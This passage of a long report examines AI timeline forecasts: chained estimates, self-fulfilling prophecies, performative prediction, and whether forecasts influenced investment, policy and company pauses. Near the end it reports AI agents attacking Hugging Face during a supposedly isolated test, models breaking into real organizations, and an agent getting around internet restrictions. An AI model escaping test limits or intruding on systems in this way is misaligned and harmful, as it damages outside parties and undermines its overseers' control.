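By late 2026, events had tested the chip step more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the chip company Nvidia was earning about $16 billion a year from data centres in early 2023. They called its past growth of about 50% a year "blistering" and considered another twenty years of it an aggressive assumption. According to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026), data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in a single quarter, an annual rate about 22 times the earlier one. Higher prices account for some of the increase, so chip production has grown less than revenue, and a few years of fast growth don't guarantee fifteen more. Still, their 46% estimate for this step now looks too low unless AI needs an enormous number of chips.

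Events have also weakened an assumption behind several steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would greatly speed up technological progress before it became transformative, because steam engines, electricity and computers all took decades to have their full effect. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against this assumption for software, but we can infer much less from it about chip factories and robots, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the longest delays.

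The learning step has been partly tested in coding, where AI can practise on thousands of automatically checked problems at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mentioned simulated practice and many agents learning in parallel as possible solutions. Their harder cases were skills that AI can practise only in the real world, such as baking a soufflé, and success at coding doesn't show whether the step holds for those. The steps about the cost limit and robots remain largely untested. No war or pandemic has stopped chip production so far, but this is weak evidence that none will, because most of the twenty years are still to come.

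Even if the 0.4% was reasonable in 2023, it doesn't contradict an early date for the automated coder, which is a far easier milestone.

### What to ask of a chained forecast

Any chained forecast may include steps that the later ones don't require. In AI 2027, AI matches the best human researchers before it becomes superintelligent, but sheer speed might let it become superintelligent without matching them first. If so, a long delay in matching them would not necessarily delay the later milestones.

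Each estimate should also assume that the earlier steps have happened. The AI 2027 team estimated the gaps between milestones this way, but it had to imagine a company at each milestone, so Yudkowsky's warning about imagined successes applies to the team as much as to sceptics.

A forecast can be wrong even when every estimate in its chain is sound, because it may leave out other routes to transformative AI. For example, a forecast that follows one leading company may give too late a date if a rival develops it first by a different method.

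Shared errors are the hardest to notice because each step can look reasonable on its own. If AI 2027 overestimated AI's effect on research speed by a factor of two at every step, every gap should be twice as long, and the ten months from the median inputs would become twenty. Running the simulation more times would not reveal the mistake, since every run uses the same speed-ups.

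## How can a forecast change what it predicts?

The calculations in the earlier sections assume that a forecast has no effect on when the predicted event happens, but people act on forecasts. A company that expects a rival to have an automated coder in two years may work faster, and a government that expects the same may intervene. Social scientists have studied this problem since the 1920s, mostly for prices, elections and bank failures. They have mainly asked whether a published forecast can still be right.

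### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948). Merton imagined a rumour in 1932 that a healthy bank is about to fail. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank fails, because no bank can repay everyone at once. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict.

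Merton required the belief to be false at the start. Biggs (2011) found this too strict in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, because sometimes there is no fact yet for the belief to be wrong about. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, nobody can say whether it was really peaceful beforehand. Biggs asks instead whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. His test suits forecasts of new technology better than Merton's does, since the arrival date may not yet be settled when the forecaster writes.

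Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief was true all along. Merton had already warned that the prophet will point to events as proof of having been right. A forecaster's good record therefore can't show whether the forecaster foresaw events or helped to cause them. Researchers can sometimes find out by changing beliefs at random, but not when everyone has already read the forecast. For example, they have told teachers that certain randomly chosen pupils had high potential, then compared those pupils' later results with everyone else's.

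A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the inhabitants repent, and God spares the city. Merton called this kind of forecast a "suicidal prophecy" but left it out of his essay. The usual term now is "self-defeating forecast."

The philosopher Karl Popper called any influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, an oracle warns a king that his son will kill him. The king abandons the baby, who grows up without knowing his father and kills him in a quarrel. In *Unended Quest*, Popper recalled that he once thought this effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences. He gave up the idea because in biology, too, expectations can help bring about what is expected.

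A prediction can prevent the outcome it predicts. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum gave the example of a fire-control system that corrects its aim when it predicts a miss. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) complained that writers were using "reflexive prediction" to mean quite different things. In this report, a reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the chance or the date of what it predicts.

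### Can a published forecast be correct?

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the pessimistic answer to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can defeat themselves. Suppose farmers hear that wheat will be expensive next year. They plant more, and the price falls. If the forecaster allows for this and announces a low price, they plant less and the price rises, so adjusting the forecast seems only to make it wrong in the other direction.

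Two papers published in 1954 showed a way out. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, dealt with prices, and the social scientist Herbert Simon dealt with the effect of polls on elections. Both looked for a fixed point, which is a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarizes Grunberg and Modigliani's model in one equation:

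**p = R(P)**

P is the published forecast, p is what actually happens, and R describes how the outcome depends on the forecast, so p = R(P). A forecast is correct if R(P) equals P.

A graph shows why such a forecast exists. Suppose a price can only be between $0 and $10. The horizontal axis is the published forecast, and the vertical axis is the actual price. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve shows the actual price that each forecast would produce. When the forecast is $0, the actual price can't be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. When the forecast is $10, the actual price can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

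The argument assumes only that the outcome stays within bounds and varies continuously with the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. The direction of people's reaction doesn't matter. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, extends the argument to several numbers at once, such as the dates of four milestones.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the hard part of social forecasting is making a correct private prediction, one that isn't published. If forecasters understand a system well enough to do that, people's reactions to a public forecast don't by themselves prevent it from being correct.

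### A forecast of a date

Suppose people expect a technology in four years, and it will arrive in four years if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecaster then announces a wait of *a* years, everyone believes it, and the actual wait becomes *y* years:

**y = 4 + s × (a − 4)**

The number *s* measures the reaction. It is positive if people move the date towards the forecast, perhaps because investors spend more on a technology that seems close, and negative if they move it away, perhaps because an early date alarms regulators.

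If *s* is 0.5, announcing two years produces a wait of three years. The forecast is then wrong by one year instead of two, so it is partly self-fulfilling. If *s* is −0.5, the same announcement produces a wait of five years, so the forecast is self-defeating.

The forecaster could try to correct the mistake by announcing the wait that the previous forecast would have produced, then doing the same for each new forecast. For an event that happens only once, the forecaster would have to work out these corrections in advance or publish revisions before the event. The table shows the results of these corrections.

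| Reaction *s* | First forecast (years) | Later forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.9 | Settles at 4 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 5, 3.5, 4.25, 3.9 | Settles at 4 |
| −1.5 | 3 | 5.5, 1.75, 7.4 | Never settles |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.5, 1.75, 0.6 | Moves steadily away from 4 |

A forecast of four years would be correct in every row. Each correction multiplies the forecast's distance from four by *s*, so repeated corrections approach four only if *s* is between −1 and 1. When *s* is −1.5, correcting a forecast of 7.4 years gives a negative wait, which is impossible. If negative results are replaced with zero, the forecasts alternate between zero and ten years forever and never reach four.

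When *s* is above 1, beliefs affect the outcome so strongly that a small error grows, as in Merton's bank run. There can also be more than one correct forecast, because the bank survives if everyone expects it to survive and fails if everyone expects it to fail. A forecaster whom everyone believes then determines which happens.

A forecaster who knows *s* doesn't need repeated corrections, because one forecast and its result are enough:

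**correct forecast = (y − s × a) ÷ (1 − s)**

With *s* at −1.5, announcing three years produces a wait of 5.5, and the formula gives (5.5 + 4.5) ÷ 2.5, or four years. A rough value of *s* is good enough here if its sign is right. Using −1 gives 4.25 years, and repeating the calculation gets closer to four. But using 0.5, which has the wrong sign, gives eight years, much further from four than the original forecast of three.

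### When no forecast is correct

Sudden reactions cause a different problem: they can leave no correct date to announce. Suppose any forecast under three years frightens governments into a pause that extends the wait to eight years, while any other forecast leaves the wait at 2.5 years. Every forecast under three years is then too short, and every other forecast is too long. On the graph, the curve drops from eight to 2.5 at the three-year mark without meeting the diagonal.

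Governments rarely have such an exact trigger. Suppose instead that the chance of a pause falls steadily from 100% for a two-year forecast to zero for a four-year one. A forecast of 3.6 years then creates a 20% chance of a pause, and the average wait is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2.5, or 3.6 years. The forecast is correct as an average, even though the actual wait will be eight years with a pause or 2.5 without one. Publishing both waits with their probabilities would be more informative. The forecaster would still have to calculate the answer directly, because each year added to the forecast in this range cuts the average wait by 2.75 years, so repeated corrections would overshoot rather than settle.

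A reader's comment on the blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes a more everyday failure, in which a friend running a half-marathon tries to prove your forecast of their time wrong. The comment also points out that forecasting a category correctly can be impossible, as when naming either candidate as the winner of an election makes the other one win. Giving each candidate's probability usually avoids this, because a probability, unlike a named winner, can change gradually.

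The assumption of bounds can also fail. If a government always delayed a technology until one year after the published date, the arrival date would vary smoothly with the forecast, but every forecast would be a year too early. Forecasters can restore the bounds by giving the probability that the technology will arrive before a fixed date, since a probability is between 0% and 100%.

It is not obvious whether a real economy meets the assumptions. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

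### What the forecaster has to know

Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know all of R, including how far people will believe the forecast.

In the dating example, the correct forecast depends on how much people believe the forecaster. The figures here keep *s* at 0.5, apply the formula to whatever wait people expect, and assume that they expected six years before the forecast. With no forecast, the technology arrives in five years. If everyone fully believes the forecaster, the correct forecast is four years. If people move only halfway towards the forecast, it is about 4.7 years. A forecaster who overestimates his own influence will therefore be wrong even if he understands the technology perfectly.

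Small forecast errors can also persist. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 model by the economist Rothschild in which the price of a farm product swings up and down. The swings can shrink until the price settles if public forecasts are perfect, but the price never settles if they are imperfect.

Palacio-Vera's own model requires less of the forecaster. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the forecaster's main problem is credibility, because a forecast that everyone fully believes can bring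 about the outcome it predicts, even when no private forecast could have been correct.

The result for hermits is encouraging for traffic forecasts, since drivers make the same choice every day and learn from their mistakes. It is less encouraging for forecasts of when a technology will first arrive, since people have no earlier arrivals to learn from.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists began studying the problem because companies and hospitals now act on predictions from machine learning. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will develop heart disease, a doctor may respond with treatment that prevents it. The prediction then looks wrong in the patient's record. Developers often respond to such changes by retraining the model on newer data, but the retrained model changes people's behaviour again.

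*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of this process. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that arise when people use it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that arise from the stable model's use. Stability is the machine-learning version of the fixed point, and developers have no reason to retrain a stable model.

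A stable model need not be optimal. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *p* that a building project will finish on time. A confident forecast attracts money and workers, so the actual probability *q* is 30% plus half of *p*. A common way to score such forecasts is the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Its expected value is:

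**expected error = (q − p)² + q × (1 − q)**

The first part is the penalty for announcing the wrong probability. The second part comes from the project's own uncertainty, and is greatest when the project is equally likely to succeed or fail.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

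The stable forecast is 60%, which is also the only honest one. Announcing 100% gives the lowest error, because it makes success more likely and the result easier to predict, but that forecast isn't stable. After a 100% announcement, projects would succeed 80% of the time, and a forecaster looking back at them would conclude that 80% would have been a better announcement. However, announcing 80% would lower the actual probability of success to 70% and raise the error.

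If the forecaster keeps correcting in this way, the announcements go from 100% to 80%, 70% and 65%, and settle at 60%. This happens because each extra percentage point in the forecast changes the actual probability by less than one point, the same condition as *s* being between −1 and 1 in the dating example. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining converges for more complicated models. Roughly, the data must change smoothly as the model changes, and weakly enough compared with how sharply the error increases as the model moves away from the best one. Under those conditions, retraining leads to a stable model whose error is close to the minimum.

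Performative prediction doesn't explain why people react to a forecast as they do. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, contrasts it with models that derive people's behaviour from their goals. Performative prediction instead assumes that the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. It can therefore cover reactions that nobody fully understands, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how strong they will be.

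Later work relaxed some of these limits. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more realistic, since people react to what a model predicts, and two neural networks with different parameters can make the same predictions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that stable models can be far from optimal and identified conditions under which developers can search for the optimal model directly instead of only retraining.

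When the optimal forecast differs from the stable one, forecasters have an incentive to be dishonest. In the building example, someone paid for accuracy would announce 100% while believing the chance was 80%. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study this problem for an AI system scored on predictions that influence the world. As the title suggests, training that ignores a prediction's effect on the outcome leads the system to a fixed point. A forecaster trained this way in the building example would treat the actual probability as given and keep moving its announcement towards it, ending at 60%.

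### Forecasting without continuity

Perdomo showed in 2025 that forecasts can be calibrated even if people react suddenly, as long as outcomes stay within bounds and the forecaster can choose forecasts at random. His method starts with an algorithm that makes forecasts over many rounds and learns from its errors. The algorithm has to work even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster then picks at random from the forecasting rules the algorithm used in those rounds. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

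The case of the sudden pause shows why randomness helps. Suppose the forecaster announces exactly three years ten times out of eleven, which leads to a wait of 2.5 years, and just under three years the other time, which leads to a wait of 8 years. The average wait is (10 × 2.5 + 8) ÷ 11, or three years, which matches the average forecast. Yet every forecast is wrong, either by six months or by five years. Being right on average is useful when forecasting for thousands of patients or loans, but not for one technology that will arrive once.

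Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the probability the forecaster announces. A forecaster who always says 50% is then perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which events will happen. One who always says 100% is also calibrated, and is never wrong. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every statistical test of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. He adds that the record may look as though the forecaster had no influence, the misunderstanding Biggs describes in people involved in self-fulfilling prophecies.

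### Making the reaction a condition

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts instead. In the pause example, the forecaster can announce 2.5 years without a pause and eight years with one. Unlike a single date, these statements remain correct whatever governments do.

The post argues that conditional forecasts would also help climate scientists. If scientists predict severe harm, governments may act and prevent it, so the prediction looks wrong. If they predict the milder harm that will remain after governments act, they may weaken the concern that makes governments act. With conditional forecasts, they can publish both predictions, one for if governments act and one for if they don't.

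But conditional forecasts leave out how likely each condition is. A reader who wants to know when the technology will arrive still needs the probability of a pause, and publishing that probability may change it. To get it right, the forecaster has to know whether publishing it will make a pause more or less likely, by how much, and whether governments will react gradually or all at once.

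## Have forecasts changed the course of AI development?

Forecasts of transformative AI have reached investors, company leaders and politicians, but it is much harder to show that any of them acted differently as a result. A forecast's influence is documented if a decision-maker, or a record from the time, links a decision to it. Without such evidence, influence is still plausible if the forecast reached the people who made the decision and could have affected what they did. If the decision was already under way, or something else explains it just as well, it may have followed the forecast by coincidence.

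### Moore's law as a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, which would take chips from about 60 components to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

The chip industry later turned Moore's observation into a schedule. A new generation of chips needs new manufacturing machines, materials and design software at about the same time, and a supplier that is ready years before the others may lose money. In the early 1990s American chip companies began publishing joint roadmaps of what the industry would need and when. Companies in Europe and Asia joined them later in the decade. Moore came to call his law more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind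 if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

Companies also tried to beat the dates. The 1994 roadmap gave 2001 as the date for chips with features 0.18 micrometres wide, and the 1997 edition moved it to 1999. It is well documented that companies planned around the forecast.

It is unknown how much faster chips improved as a result. Moore's trend had already lasted more than 25 years when the first joint roadmap appeared, although individual companies may have used it as a target before then. Many other technologies have improved at a fairly steady exponential rate without a similar roadmap or target. Béla Nagy and colleagues found this pattern in a 2013 study of the costs of 62 technologies, from industrial chemicals to solar panels. Technical obstacles could also delay chipmakers despite the target. Intel took about five years, instead of the usual two, to move from its 14-nanometre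 process to its 10-nanometre one.

AI companies have no joint roadmap like the chip industry's. But that industry shows that a forecast can speed up a technology even if it contains no new scientific information, because suppliers who all expect the same date can invest with less risk.

### Investment and *Situational Awareness*

The AI forecast with the clearest link to investment is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", with superintelligence soon after. He also predicted that a single computing cluster would cost more than a trillion dollars by 2030, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

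Aschenbrenner then started an investment firm with the same name as the essay. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was managing more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025. This is documented influence, since people gave him money to invest on the basis of his forecast. But the effect on AI development was probably small. The four largest American technology companies spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and $1.5 billion is less than 0.4% of that. Buying existing shares in a company also doesn't directly pay for its data centres.

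Increased spending by the big companies would be a larger effect, but it is difficult to credit Aschenbrenner's essay with that because they were already planning to spend more. Three months before the essay appeared, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a data centre that could cost $100 billion, and Aschenbrenner used such plans as evidence for his forecast. He may still have made outside investors more willing to fund the spending.

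Sarma and colleagues write that models of computing power and take-off "increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI". They also treat investment as evidence for forecasts, because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong. Both claims may be true, but using them together risks counting the same evidence twice. If investors spend more because they have read an early forecast, and forecasters then move their dates earlier because of the spending, the forecasters are partly responding to the early forecast. The new date may still be right, because the extra chips are real, but it no longer has independent support from investors' judgment.

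Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic who studies AI's effects on society, describes a similar loop in venture capital. In Jessica's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast interview for the magazine Reboot, Huang says that investors put money into a fashionable technology, which then wins its market because of the money. This plausibly explains how one product beats another, but it explains less well how quickly researchers solve a technical problem, since money can't buy every kind of progress.

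### Political readers

Some forecasts have reached people close to the top of the American government. Zvi says in *AI #117* (2025) that Ivanka Trump has read *Situational Awareness* and that Vice President JD Vance has read AI 2027.

Vance was almost certainly referring to AI 2027, without naming it, when he told Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He said this in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, a podcast episode of 21 May 2025, when AI 2027 had been out for seven weeks. Six days earlier, Douthat had released *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, with Daniel Kokotajlo as his guest.

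In his interview with Douthat, Vance played down the risk to jobs but worried about cybersecurity collapsing and AI interfering with communications in space. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Zvi found this more serious than he had expected and thought Vance might accept a pause if China joined it.

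Vice President Vance's reading of AI 2027 is documented, but nobody has shown that it changed a policy, and any effect on the race with China is at most plausible. The administration's policy was older than the forecast. President Trump ordered a plan for American leadership in AI in January 2025, and Vance told a summit in Paris that February that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. AI 2027 came out in April. The plan the White House published in July, *Winning the Race*, continued the existing policy.

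*Situational Awareness* is slightly more likely to have influenced that race. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Five months earlier, Aschenbrenner had compared the government effort he expected to the same project. This resemblance makes influence plausible, but it could also be a coincidence, since the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison and the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022.

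In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also said that officials negotiating the current EU budget had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that they now expected it in 2026. Zvi reports that she used the change to argue for a more flexible budget. This is good evidence that the revised forecast influenced her argument, but poor evidence that the budget would otherwise have been different, because officials often want flexibility for other reasons.

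Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have generally underused forecasts, partly because most forecasts don't show how a particular decision would change the outcome. For example, a government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still can't tell whether a new law would change that chance to 10% or 30%. This is a reason to doubt that forecasts have had much effect on governments, even when politicians read them.

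### OpenAI's public deadlines

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, since an intern can still need help, but the claim depends heavily on the definition.

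A company's target differs from an outsider's forecast because the company can help make it come true. OpenAI can move researchers and chips to the project, and it decides what counts as success. If OpenAI meets the date, it may be because the target sped up the work, because managers knew roughly how the work was going when they chose the date, or because the definition of success was easy to satisfy. OpenAI has not published anything that would distinguish between these explanations.

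Anthropic is a rough comparison. It did not have OpenAI's deadline, yet METR found that its progress had sped up at about the same time. Better coding agents helped both companies, so OpenAI would probably have had something like a research intern by late 2026 even if it had not announced that goal. The announcement could plausibly have brought the date forward, but there is no sign that it did so by much.

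The second target is still open. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. Rivals who expect OpenAI to meet this date have a reason to hurry, whether or not the date speeds up OpenAI's own work.

### The charge against AI 2027

Shortly after AI 2027 appeared, Huang argued on Twitter that trying to predict AI accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the authors' emphasis on their forecasting records, combined with a smooth and detailed story, would make readers see the outcome as inevitable. She also complained that the authors had put their hope that the story would not come true in a footnote.

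In the interview, Huang added that AI 2027 gives most readers nothing to do. Its two endings depend on how a small committee votes, and in the better one, "virtuous people" win power struggles. She contrasted this with climate policy, where countries and institutions have to coordinate. A friend of hers who works in AI safety had found the story depressing. If many people in the field gave up, the forecast could make a bad outcome more likely without making AI arrive any sooner.

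Jessica compared the danger to the early Cold War. Once a government believes that a rival wants to escalate, it interprets whatever the rival does as escalation and responds in kind, which gives the rival a reason to escalate. A forecast of a race between the United States and China could have the same effect. The American government might speed up AI development because it expects China to, and China might then speed up in response.

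Kokotajlo replied to Huang on Twitter, and she summarized his answer in the interview. He did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he doubted the authors would influence developers much. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, and thought people who knew where AI was heading by default would understand these better. He also preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to fix the problem, because he didn't think there were any "adults in the room".

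AI 2027 similarly says it aims to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. Its website invites readers to debate the scenario and write their own, with thousands of dollars in prizes planned for the best alternatives.

Huang accepted that this made sense but thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence. She would have preferred him to wait and publish the forecast and recommendations together. Vance's interview soon gave her some support, since it showed that the vice president had read the forecast. Kokotajlo's answer is also in some tension with the forecast's aim of starting a public conversation, which requires influence. He could reply that he expected to affect the public more than the companies, whose staff already believed that powerful AI was close.

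Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic can see unreleased models, so they can learn little about the pace of progress from an outside forecast. Investors and governments know less, so they are more likely to change course after reading one.

An older case shows that warnings about AI can speed up its development. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about the dangers of AI, had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Part of this is easy to confirm, since DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had helped to found.

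This influence is documented, although Altman may have exaggerated to tease a critic. Yudkowsky reached people who were deciding whether to start or fund an AI company when few others took AGI seriously. By 2025 hundreds of billions of dollars were already going into AI, so one more warning could make much less difference. The charge that AI 2027 sped up development is therefore plausible but unsupported. The charge that it encouraged people to think in terms of a race has somewhat more support, but the evidence is also mostly about who read it.

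### The calls to slow down in 2026

Forecasts could also slow development by alarming people. In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as ETV Bharat reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, according to the Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

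These appeals came during a series of security incidents. In July about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. The letter also appeared in July, so its timing is weak evidence of whether forecasts or incidents had alarmed people.

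The Indian Express presents Amodei's essay as a response to the hacking incidents, while ETV Bharat presents it as a response to growing concern about runaway AI. His argument also seems to have drawn on a forecast. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main driver of recent advances, which is a reason to slow down even if no agent has attacked anyone. It is fair to say that expectations about AI research had a documented influence here, but they were Amodei's own expectations, formed with access to Anthropic's data. The news reports don't link the essay to AI 2027 or any other published timeline.

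Companies' actions are better evidence than their written statements. The table lists the main pauses and delays of the following months, each with the date the company announced it or the date it became public.

| Date in 2026 | What the company paused or delayed | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on its unreleased model Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
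| 18 August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic: its riskier training environments, for several weeks | The break-ins at three organizations |
| Late September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around restrictions on internet access |
| 30 November | Anthropic: its next base model, by at least six weeks | METR's assessment, and Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold for acceleration |

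The incidents explain most of this. AI 2027 had been public for fifteen months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced its first pauses within weeks of the attack. When OpenAI paused work in September, it said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, not after a forecast date. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed American government websites rather than to the agent in the table, but in either case OpenAI was responding to something AI had already done.

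The pause of 7 August is different, because OpenAI acted on what Astra might be able to do. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, a Reuters report from August, reports that the company could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level. The influence of a prediction is documented here, but the prediction was about a single model that already existed. The pause is therefore little evidence about the influence of forecasts that look years ahead. Those may have mattered earlier, when OpenAI defined the critical level. No model was near that level then, so OpenAI's staff presumably expected that one would be.

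Anthropic's delay in November is the best candidate for a slowdown caused by a forecast about AI research. It came 25 days after METR published its assessment and 20 days after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expected from future models. Amodei gave security and alignment as his reasons. The forecast and the summer's incidents both plausibly made those concerns more urgent, and he did not say how much each influenced the decision.

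Amodei's essay had a clearer effect on oversight. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise requires a company to train its models more slowly. One of the unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined finished training in September or October, around the time of the essay or after it.

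### Why Anthropic redacted METR's evidence

Earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had asked METR to assess its progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company did so "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate". This is a documented case of an internal forecast leading to better measurement. The AI Futures Project then used that measurement to move its own forecast earlier.

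METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The redactions covered most of the key evidence. METR quotes Anthropic as saying they were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redacted evidence was hard even to describe without revealing it.

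McCandlish said that the redacted details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other companies a roadmap "to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat also quotes METR's complaint that the public now has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

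Anthropic let METR publish the twofold figure for its pace but withheld much of the evidence explaining it. It had documented its fear that rivals would use such information to copy its methods, which would speed up AI development. The published figure could still speed up development by making rivals hurry once they learned how fast Anthropic was moving.

The commercial reason is also enough to explain the redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and any company would try to keep competitors from learning how it had doubled its pace. McCandlish may have been equally sincere about safety. Both reasons favored the same decision, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have published more if competitors could not have benefited from the information.

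In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from its assessment, because forecasters need it to judge whether the acceleration will last. He also reports that the assessment persuaded many people to expect transformative AI sooner. The public saw its alarming conclusion without much of the evidence that could have strengthened or weakened it.

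### Why the counterfactual is hard to establish

To know whether a forecast changed AI development, we would have to know what would have happened without it, which we cannot observe. The same events also usually affect both forecasts and decisions. When a new model does unexpectedly well, for example, forecasters move their dates earlier, investors spend more and politicians start to worry. Even if the forecast comes out before investors and politicians react, it may not have caused their reactions.

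People's accounts of their own decisions are only weak evidence of whether forecasts influenced them. A politician may cite a forecast to support a policy already chosen, and an executive who followed a forecast may prefer to take credit for the idea. Companies also keep most of the relevant records private, including those that show how they decide what to spend on chips.

Even a large influence on AI development could be hard to detect from the dates when milestones arrive. Suppose a forecast persuaded companies to buy 10% more computing power. Under Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb for how research depends on computing power, research would go about 4% faster. A milestone three years away would then arrive about six weeks early, or about six months early with 50% more computing power. The rule leaves out the benefit of larger training runs, so the true effect might be greater. But in August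 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of the automated coder was more than three years wide, and nobody could detect a six-week shift in a date that uncertain.

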